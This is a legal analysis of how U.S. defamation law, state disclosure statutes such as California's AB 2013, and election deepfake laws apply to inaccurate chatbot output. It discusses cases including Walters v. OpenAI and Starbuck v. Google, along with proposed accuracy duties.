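A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can sue the developer for defamation without the FTC's help. Defamation is one of the historic exceptions to free-speech protection, and a developer that loses has to pay damages for its model's false answer. These suits are the clearest example of American law penalising inaccurate AI output. The First Amendment still limits them, mainly by making the result depend on how careful the developer was.

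### What a plaintiff must prove

Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the elements of defamation in Delaware, which are similar elsewhere. The statement must be about the plaintiff and defamatory, meaning that it would damage someone's reputation. The defendant must have published it, which only requires communicating it to one other person. That person must understand its defamatory meaning, and the plaintiff must suffer an injury.

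Defamation law does not apply to most scientific disputes because the statement must be about the plaintiff. A chatbot that says vaccines cause autism defames nobody. If it says that a named pediatrician took bribes to hide the link, she can sue, and the court can decide whether she took bribes without deciding whether vaccines cause autism.

The Constitution also requires proof of fault. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an official in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained small factual errors. The Supreme Court threw out the award because people would stop criticising officials if any mistake could cost them that much. It held that a public official must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The defendant need not have acted out of spite. The Court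 later extended the rule to public figures. Both officials and public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

Private people can win more easily than public figures. *Gertz* lets them recover for proven harm if the defendant was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, because they have less chance to answer a falsehood publicly and usually haven't sought attention. The First Amendment might allow liability without fault when the subject is of no public concern, but almost all states require negligence in such cases too, according to Eugene Volokh's post *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* on The Volokh Conspiracy.

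An algorithm has no state of mind, so courts have to examine the people behind it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing or training its model, or in failing to correct it after a complaint. It adds that Section 230 may not protect the company, since it covers what users post and a chatbot's answer may count as the company's own product.

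### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open his link and had no information about the period when the group filed the suit. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money.

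ChatGPT's false account, as reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, describes Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer and accuses him of manipulating bank statements to hide the theft. He was actually one of its media spokesmen. When Riehl asked for the whole complaint, ChatGPT made that up as well. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, so he was unusually well placed to recognize the error. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

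Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the grounds for her ruling at length.

She first held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", would not have taken it as fact without checking. Riehl himself hadn't believed it. This reasoning depends heavily on who was asking, since a potential sponsor who knew nothing about the foundation might have believed the output.

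Cason also found no negligence, because Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how much care it took.

Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice for this claim, and he couldn't do that either. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone "to great lengths" to reduce hallucination. Walters did not rebut this or show that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

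Finally, he could not recover damages. He conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual harm. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required proof of actual malice.

Factuality training was therefore part of OpenAI's defence, which gives other developers a legal reason to do the same and keep records of it. Goldman, a law professor, warns that the largest company more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller rivals may not. He also reads the ruling as implying that steps against hallucination always rule out actual malice. That rule would be too generous, because a company can work hard on accuracy in general and still ignore one accusation that it knows is false.

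Better accuracy could also weaken OpenAI's first defence. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that, as people come to trust AI at work, courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight. If a model is right 99 times out of 100, a reader has good reason to believe the one wrong answer. A disclaimer also can't waive the rights of the person defamed, since that person may never have used the product.

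A German court has already rejected a defense based on warnings. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* reports that on May 28, 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that its search engine generates. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary was a self-contained statement that gave no sign of being unreliable, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal. The court wasn't applying the First Amendment, but an American jury could reason about readers in the same way.

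### Starbuck and Wolf River

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements from its AI. They settled in August, and he then advised the company on AI bias. A court could hardly have ordered Meta to take his advice, but Meta was free to agree to it. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) reports that technology companies settle most such claims in the United States because they fear that a verdict would encourage more.

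Starbuck sued Google that October, seeking $15 million. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Google's spokesman replied that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, that the company had addressed in 2023. But the suit is based on 22 statements that all date from August to October 2025. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and participation in the January 6 Capitol riot. One said Starbuck had lied about military service, much as Alvarez did. Starbuck says Google's AI fabricated these claims and the sources for them, and Google has not argued that any of them is true.

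In July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google, but she didn't find Google liable. At this stage a Delaware judge decides only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so Adams assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, but Adams had no evidence of which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

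The most important allegation is that Google had notice. Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams, who hadn't seen the letters, thought it possible that they identified those falsehoods and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and that those people did nothing.

The contents of the complaints to Google could decide the case. If they described an invented rape accusation and the model then repeated it, Google would look like a publisher that knew the accusation was false. If the model invented something new each time, no one at Google could have known of the next falsehood. Even so, a company that knows its model keeps inventing crimes for one man knows much more than OpenAI knew about Walters, and it could put extra checks on his name without predicting the next accusation. That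 knowledge and ability to act should be enough for a jury to consider recklessness.

Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He says that Google's AI generated admissions that it had spread falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had an "engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike politically. Adams let both admissions count for now. But a chatbot normally has no access to other users' conversations or its developer's motives, so the admissions may be hallucinations too, and Google's records would be far better evidence.

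Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have a better case for negligence. Late in 2024, customers began cancelling contracts. Some told the company they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. If the state court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company won't have to prove actual malice. It also says that, unlike Walters, it has readers who believed the falsehood and acted on it.

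The plaintiffs in two suits from June 2026 complain of a subtler error, saying that AI summaries of real documents overstated what the documents alleged. Newspapers often face the same complaint. Volokh counts the two as the eighth and ninth AI libel suits in American courts in *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

### What developers can change

A name filter is probably the easiest response to implement, because it checks each finished answer before the user sees it and doesn't change the model. Volokh describes a version in which the developer keeps a table of false accusations that people have reported and blocks answers that repeat them. Models seldom word a claim the same way twice, so the filter has to recognise paraphrases. It will miss some and block some harmless sentences. A filter that stopped every answer linking Walters to embezzlement would also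 block the news that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of it.

In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh proposes that developers verify that any quotation in a model's output exists. If they can't, he thinks the model should stop using quotation marks, because readers take quoted words to be real. He also proposes that software recheck any answer that alleges misconduct. ChatGPT once told him that a law professor had faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim as soon as he asked for more detail. An automatic recheck might have caught that error before he saw it.

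A system that searched court records before reporting a lawsuit might have avoided the error about Wolf River. It wouldn't have prevented the errors alleged in June 2026, because the documents involved in those existed. The developer would also need to check that the source fully supports each sentence.

Training can make a model more reluctant to accuse people. A developer could set the penalty for a false accusation at 19 times the reward for a correct answer, so that the model abstains unless it is more than 95% sure. However, the model would also withhold many true accusations. A correction process is more selective because it starts from errors that someone has found. Staff check a complaint, block the false claim, and add the question to the next round of training.

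### Is a verdict an order to train for accuracy?

If a Minnesota jury found Google negligent because its software reported a lawsuit without checking that it existed, other developers' lawyers would soon recommend adding that check. The verdict would therefore work somewhat like a regulation. It would also be state action, as any court award of damages is.

Still, the court would order Google to pay damages, not to train its model in a particular way. Google could search court records, make the model abstain, stop summarising lawsuits about small companies, or accept the risk and buy insurance. Some of these responses would not make the model more accurate.

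The court would also judge one past statement about one plaintiff, after hearing both sides. Public records show whether Minnesota sued Wolf River, and a new attorney general can't change that. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court put the burden of proving falsity on private plaintiffs who sue the press over matters of public concern, so the speaker wins if falsity remains in doubt. An agency that writes an answer key decides what is true for everyone in advance, often without an identified injured person.

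This difference shrinks as the theory of negligence becomes more general. A jury can fault a developer for failing to check quotations without taking a side in any public dispute, but a jury that decides the developer should have penalised guessing more heavily would be revising the scoring rule for every subject because of one false accusation. Volokh would limit that risk by borrowing from product liability law, under which a plaintiff normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design. JOTWELL, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, describes a similar proposal by Nina Brown to treat AI defamation as a design defect. If a court required the plaintiff to identify a specific, workable precaution, it would be ruling on that precaution rather than on how cautious a model should be in general.

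### Blocking the truth about real people

Liability could also suppress accurate statements, an objection Volokh sets out in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins, and juries may favour an injured person over a large corporation. Developers would therefore limit what their models say about named people. A parent who asked whether a youth coach had a criminal conviction might get a refusal even if the conviction was public record. New companies would suffer most because they can't easily pay for lawyers or insurance.

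The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that the chilling effect of defamation liability on AI developers may be greater than the one in *Sullivan*. A developer can't review every answer the way a newspaper can read every sentence before printing it, so it may stop its model from discussing whole subjects.

Under negligence liability, precautions meant to protect private people could also make a model more cautious in what it says about public officials, which is speech *Sullivan* exists to protect. A reporter usually knows whether a story concerns a senator or a private citizen, but Volokh doubts that a model can reliably tell. Checks on quotations and court records would inhibit little speech about officials because true statements pass them, but refusals and name filters would inhibit much more.

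Defenders of liability reply that carmakers and drug companies also pay for the injuries they cause. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an overcautious carmaker doesn't deprive anyone of information. Another reply comes from The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, where Volokh considers whether the law should treat an AI answer like a tip to the police, as a starting point that someone else will investigate. He answers that many users won't look any further. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice won't check the quotation, because there are plenty of other doctors. Wolf River's account of its cancelled contracts fits that prediction.

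Volokh's main proposal is to hold AI companies liable after notice. Once someone alerts a company that its model is inventing a particular accusation, the company would have to take reasonable steps to block it, though it need not succeed every time. A company that ignored the warning would be at least reckless, so even a public figure could sue. Volokh relies on *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court found that a newspaper may have acted with actual malice when nobody there listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. Similarly, bookshops can be liable for a libellous book once they learn what it contains. Volokh is inclined not to make the developer investigate when a credible source has made an accusation and the accused person merely denies it.

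This approach suits hallucinations well, since a developer can often confirm that a quotation or a criminal conviction doesn't exist. But people whom a model has accurately accused could abuse it by sending notices, and blocking an answer is easier than checking it. Courts could reduce the incentive to block without checking by protecting a developer that checked a reliable record and kept a true statement available.

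Notice would have come too late for Wolf River, which says it learned of the falsehood from customers who had already cancelled. Someone who loses a job offer over an invented conviction may never learn the reason. So there is a good case for still letting private people sue for negligence as well as under Volokh's rule, but only when an AI company failed to take precautions that would block few true answers, such as checking quotations and court records.

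## California's training data law: can government require accuracy disclosures?

A defamation verdict comes after a false answer has hurt someone, but a legislature could require developers to tell users in advance how reliable their models are. Federal agencies can get that information from vendors by contract, but a law would apply to every developer, including those that don't sell to the government. The closest case so far is a dispute over training data between California and xAI, the developer of Grok.

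### What developers must publish

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train them. The law covers both free and paid systems and applies to those released since January 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

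The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address. Most require plain facts, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them and whether they contain personal information. Two require the developer to give reasons, by describing how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and by saying whether it cleaned or modified the data and why.

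None of the required disclosure topics concerns how often the model is right. Training data is a poor guide to accuracy anyway, since a model can hallucinate even if all its source text is correct. But the law probably covers some factuality training. Fine-tuning that materially changes a model's performance requires a new disclosure, so the developer would probably have to describe the questions and reference answers it used. A developer that removed web pages linking vaccines to autism from its training text would have to disclose that it had cleaned the data, and for what purpose.

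Companies have kept their summaries general so far. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated for training. A parent can't tell from that list whether the company used the pediatricians' statement on vaccines or the CDC's page as its reference.

### xAI's objection

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm. It argued that the law was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. It also argued that the law compelled it to speak, calling AB 2013 "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement" in a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

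In its compelled-speech claim, xAI objects to having to publish a description of its product in its own name. Such a description is speech, so the claim doesn't depend on whether courts decide that Grok's answers are speech too.

xAI made the argument in detail in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related Supreme Court case. The brief quotes *Hurley* (1995), the Massachusetts parade case, where the Court said that the right not to speak extends to "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". By this argument, California can't avoid the First Amendment just by asking for facts. xAI adds that its choice of training data gives its models a competitive edge, which it would lose if rivals knew what to collect.

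### Three tests for a compelled statement

When government dictates the content of a statement, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. Two easier tests are available if the statement is commercial speech.

The more lenient test, which most disclosure rules survive, comes from *Zauderer*. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose the possible costs. A court applying *Zauderer* first asks whether the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, then whether it reasonably serves its purpose without an undue burden.

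*Central Hudson* is more demanding. New York had banned an electric utility from running advertisements that promoted the use of electricity, and the Supreme Court reviewed the ban in four steps:

1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it not misleading? If it fails either condition, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest?
3. Does the rule directly advance that interest?
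4. Is the rule no more extensive than necessary?

New York's ban served a substantial interest in saving energy, but it failed the fourth step because it also blocked advertisements for efficient appliances. The Court later explained that this step requires a reasonable fit, not the least restrictive rule possible.

Courts disagree about which test governs required disclosures. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three positions in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Some judges apply *Zauderer* when a law compels commercial speech and *Central Hudson* when a law restricts commercial speech. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* when a disclosure doesn't qualify for it. A minority would limit *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements. xAI takes that narrow view and also argues that *Central Hudson* was never meant for compelled speech.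 Under xAI's reading, disclosures required of a company that isn't advertising anything would face strict scrutiny.

### Why the judge let the law stand

On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He found that the training data summaries it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, he said, a consumer might want to know whether a developer used certain medical or scientific data, to judge whether the model is reliable enough.

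xAI said California was trying to influence Grok's answers by targeting the data behind them. It pointed to a passage about "implicit and explicit biases", but Bernal noted that this came from a labor group that supported the bill. Nothing in the statute suggested a plan to censor models.

xAI had pointed to the *Zauderer* test, and Bernal thought the law might satisfy it. He applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test instead because the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries, but he thought evidence might later show that they had little value or that the law demanded too much. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win.

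California therefore faces a difficult choice about how much detail to require. A vague summary protects trade secrets but doesn't help consumers much, which weakens the state's case at the third step, while adding detail would make the summary more useful but strengthen xAI's argument at the fourth. Requiring a measured error rate instead would avoid much of this problem, because it bears directly on reliability and anyone with access to the model can measure it without learning how the company built it.

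### The appeal and the Oregon drug case

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It points out that xAI writes its own summary and may add any explanation it likes. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about products.

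The judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. Bernal's court has paused the case in the meantime, but developers must still comply with the law. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

Forrest's question raises xAI's most persuasive point, which is that almost any fact about a company could affect someone's decision to buy from it. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI gives examples such as how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag and how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. California could answer that a state may require companies to disclose facts about what a product contains and how it performs, but not their opinions or internal deliberations. Under that rule, a state could require disclosure of a hallucination rate. AB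 2013's requirement that developers explain why they cleaned their data would be harder to defend.

The Ninth Circuit defines commercial speech broadly. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it treated an Oregon law on drug prices as a regulation of commercial speech. The law requires drug companies to explain why they raised a price, which is much closer to an internal deliberation than the size of a dataset is. Bernal relied on that decision. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug companies' challenge, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. If the justices take the case and define commercial speech narrowly, AB 2013 could face strict scrutiny.

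### Two disclosure laws that failed

California has already lost two major cases over disclosure requirements. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned crisis pregnancy centers, which counsel women against abortion. California required licensed centers to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and giving a number to call. The Supreme Court ruled against the state 5–4. It held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have advertised its services itself.

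Unlicensed centers had to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. The statement was true and concerned their own services, but the Court found the rule unjustified and unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*. California had no evidence that women were unaware of the centers' status. The rule would also have required a billboard reading "Choose Life" to carry a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages.

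In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social media company challenged AB 587, a California law that required platforms to report how their terms of service defined and handled several kinds of content, including "disinformation or misinformation", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting duties. It reasoned that a company's view on whether posts about election fraud are misinformation is a protected opinion (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, Eric Goldman's blog, 2024), and that writing this opinion into a company policy doesn't turn it into commercial speech.

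The Ninth Circuit also suggested narrower rules that would still inform consumers. According to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk, Says California Can't Force X To Disclose Content*, a platform might disclose whether it moderates certain categories without defining them, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them.

### Publishing a hallucination rate

A law could require each developer to test its model on a named benchmark and publish the hallucination rate. That rate would describe a product on the market, so under *Stolfi* it would probably be commercial speech. It would also be useful, since the rates of leading models differ so much.

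The difficulty is that the number depends on the test and on the formula. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 1 | 54 |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 10% |
| Errors as a share of answers given | 9% | 13% |

Artificial Analysis uses a formula like the one in the fourth row, which makes Model A look nine times worse. But when Model A gives an answer, that answer is less likely to be false. Both percentages are correct, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

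Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a literally true statement can fail the factual requirement because it misleads. Model A's developer would have a good argument against being required to print "hallucination rate: 90%" beside its chatbot, because many readers would think nine in ten answers were false. A law that required the first three rows of the table, with the test's name and date, would be much easier to defend. It would also give developers less reason to lower the rate by making a model decline to answer.

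A warning can violate the First Amendment even if it names the source of a disputed finding. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit struck down California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. One version accurately reported that an international agency considered the chemical probably carcinogenic and that US regulators did not. The court held that it still conveyed a scientifically disputed message that the product was dangerous. Counts of a model's right and wrong answers convey less of a message than that warning did, and people can disagree about the best scoring formula without disputing what happened in the test.

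The objection still applies, though, if the answer key covers contested questions. As with a federal benchmark, officials could reverse the key's answers, and a developer would then have to publish a worse score based on an official position it rejects. Using only questions whose answers are in a fixed record would avoid this.

A developer could also cite *NIFLA* and argue that the state should run the test and publish the results itself. That would often work for public models, though the state would have to repeat the test after each update. California could reply that *Central Hudson* requires only a reasonable fit.

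Legislators worried about *PhRMA v. O'Day* could apply the disclosure duty only to companies that advertise accuracy. A developer that calls its model "accurate" would have to print the test result next to the claim. This rule stays close to the facts of *Zauderer*, so it would probably survive even if the Supreme Court limited that case to advertising.

### Warning that answers may be wrong

A required warning such as "This chatbot can make mistakes" is true of every current model and takes no side on any subject. Most leading developers already publish something similar, so the burden would be slight. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a comparable rule from Berkeley, California, which required shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court acknowledged disagreement about the danger but did not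 think the rule forced retailers to take part in a heated political controversy.

The warning could still be unconstitutional if the state made it too intrusive. The same court blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of any advertisement for sugary drinks, because the evidence suggested that a smaller warning would be enough. A sentence beside the text box should be safe, but a paragraph before every answer probably would not be.

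A general warning that chatbots can be wrong may also tell users nothing new. California lost part of *NIFLA* because it couldn't show that women lacked the information, and developers could argue that it can't show this about chatbot users either. Evidence that many users accept answers without checking them would help the state, though it would also suggest that the existing warnings don't work. A more specific warning, such as that the model often guesses about drug doses, would be more useful if tests supported it. A warning that covered only chatbots' answers about vaccine safety would be much harder to defend, because the state would be casting doubt on one side of a public dispute.

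### Publishing a policy on "misinformation"

A duty to publish a policy on how the model handles misinformation is the most vulnerable of the three to a First Amendment challenge, because it closely resembles the rule that failed in *X Corp.* It requires the company to say which claims it considers false or dangerous, using a category the state has chosen. A test result, by contrast, reports what a model did, and a general warning applies to every model.

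The developer would have to say whether it treats a suggested link between vaccines and autism as misinformation. It would contradict the CDC's web page if it said yes and the pediatricians if it said no. It could otherwise have trained its model without taking a public position on the question. An attorney general who disliked the answer could also demand documents about it, or look for a chatbot response that departed from the stated policy and call the policy deceptive.

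Critics of AB 587 often objected to this kind of pressure. AEI quotes Eric Goldman's argument that singling out certain kinds of content in a law signals to companies that they should handle that content in ways that please regulators. A developer that expects to publish its misinformation policy may choose one the state will like and train its model to match, so a disclosure rule could change a model's answers without requiring the developer to change them.

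Supporters of such a rule can fairly argue that people who rely on a chatbot for medical information have good reason to want to know whose judgment it follows. But the state can give them much of that information without asking developers to define misinformation. The Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp.* that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech. By the same reasoning, a state might require developers to publish any accuracy instructions they already give their models, without requiring them to write new ones. It might also require them to publish a sample of the reference answers used in training, without explaining why they chose those answers. xAI would object that this reveals trade secrets, but developers would not have to adopt the state's vocabulary.

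AB 2013 mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't mention misinformation. xAI has focused on the two disclosure topics that require developers to give reasons, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that developers' reasons for cleaning data aren't controversial. That is true of removing duplicates or spam, but less so of removing pages about vaccines and autism. A developer that removed such pages could probably comply by writing that it filtered the data "to improve reliability", since the law requires only a high-level summary. If California insisted that developers list the claims they filtered out and explain why they rejected them, the law would start to look like AB 587.

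### A federal transparency bill

In Congress, a bipartisan group of House members has introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would direct the FTC to set disclosure requirements for "high-impact" foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, developers would have to disclose where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect users' data.

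Much would depend on what the FTC required developers to disclose about training. It could ask for the penalty a developer's scoring rule gives a wrong answer, a number the company already knows. It could also ask for any objective that competes with accuracy, the theory behind its 2026 proposal on steering. A developer that trained its model on the pediatricians' statement would then have to decide whether following medical consensus competes with accuracy, and the disclosure duty would have the same defect as a misinformation policy. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. Congress could follow that advice by listing the required facts in the statute instead of leaving the choice to the FTC.

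## California's election deepfake law and a legal duty to be accurate

A disclosure law gives users information about a model's reliability but doesn't restrict its answers. A legislature could go further and ban false output, though no American court appears to have ruled on such a ban for a chatbot's factual answers. The closest comparison is a dispute over election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings, usually made with AI. California passed two laws against them in 2024, and a federal judge ruled against both in August 2025.

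### A parody of Kamala Harris

Christopher Kohls posts political satire online as "Mr. Reagan". During the 2024 presidential campaign he made a fake advertisement for Kamala Harris, using AI to imitate her voice. On September 17, 2024, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839), and Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, joined the case later.

AB 2839 applied to audio and video that someone had deliberately created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would take for a real recording. It banned fakes that showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not and that were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also banned fakes about election officials, ballots or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received a banned fake could sue. Candidates could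 post fakes of themselves, and satirists could post parodies, but only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) struck it down, though the ruling protects only the people who sued. Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint even though it covered only false depictions, because it banned fakes that made a candidate look bad but allowed equally false ones that made the candidate look good. A law that stopped chatbots from inventing scandals about politicians but let them invent achievements would have the same defect.

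According to the October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, California defended AB 2839 as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, which would have made it similar to the laws that *Alvarez* left standing. Mendez found that it went further than those laws. AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, whereas fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. Unlike defamation law, it protected "electoral prospects" as well as reputations, and it let almost anyone sue, not just the person harmed.

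Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. California passed the first part of the test, because Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. The state lost on the second part, which requires the least restrictive means. Mendez thought it could have:

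- covered only false speech that actually interferes with voting, or that coerces or intimidates voters
- covered only facts that anyone can check, such as the date and place of an election
- let only candidates who had actually suffered harm sue
- relied on fact-checking, public education and existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright

California's expert said deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, and to Grok. Mendez held that California had not shown that milder measures would fail. A state defending a law on chatbots would have better evidence on this point, because most chatbot conversations are private.

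The disclaimer requirement also failed, because the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many videos and, Mendez wrote, requiring one on satire "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's own lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video. Whether a fake harms a candidate depends on who sees it, since a video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and drive others away. A law that banned "misleading" chatbot answers would probably be vague in the same way, unless it judged them against a published answer key.

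Kohls did worse in Minnesota, where it is a crime to spread a deepfake close to an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (January 2025), federal judge Laura Provinzino refused to block that law. She held that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. She also excluded a declaration by one of the state's experts, a Stanford misinformation researcher, because he had used ChatGPT to help draft it and it cited articles that do not exist. X Corp. separately challenged the Minnesota law in April 2025.

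### The law on platforms

California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. Mendez ruled against it based only on Section 230, the liability shield for websites, Courthouse News reported. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) followed, in favour of X Corp. and the video site Rumble. California had agreed not to enforce the law against the other plaintiffs, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

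California appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, argued in a March brief for the challengers that AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment because it interfered with platforms' decisions about what to carry. NetChoice (2026), the trade group that brought *Moody*, filed a brief on the same side.

AI developers can't count on Section 230, the law X Corp. won under, because it may not cover a chatbot's own answers. If a state banned false answers, a developer would probably have to rely on the First Amendment, and would then need to convince a court that the answers are speech.

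### Negligent falsehoods

Some researchers want a duty of accuracy that applies to AI systems directly. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, made the most detailed proposal before chatbots became common. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, which is what factuality training aims for. They prefer this to an honesty standard, which would require a system to say only what it believes, because an evaluator can check a statement without knowing the system's beliefs. They also fear that an honesty standard would encourage "strategic delusion", in which a system rewarded for saying something false may learn to believe it.

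No system can be right every time, so "Truthful AI" proposes a ban on "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would rise as the technology improved. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on statements that someone had challenged. Industry or government could set up these bodies.

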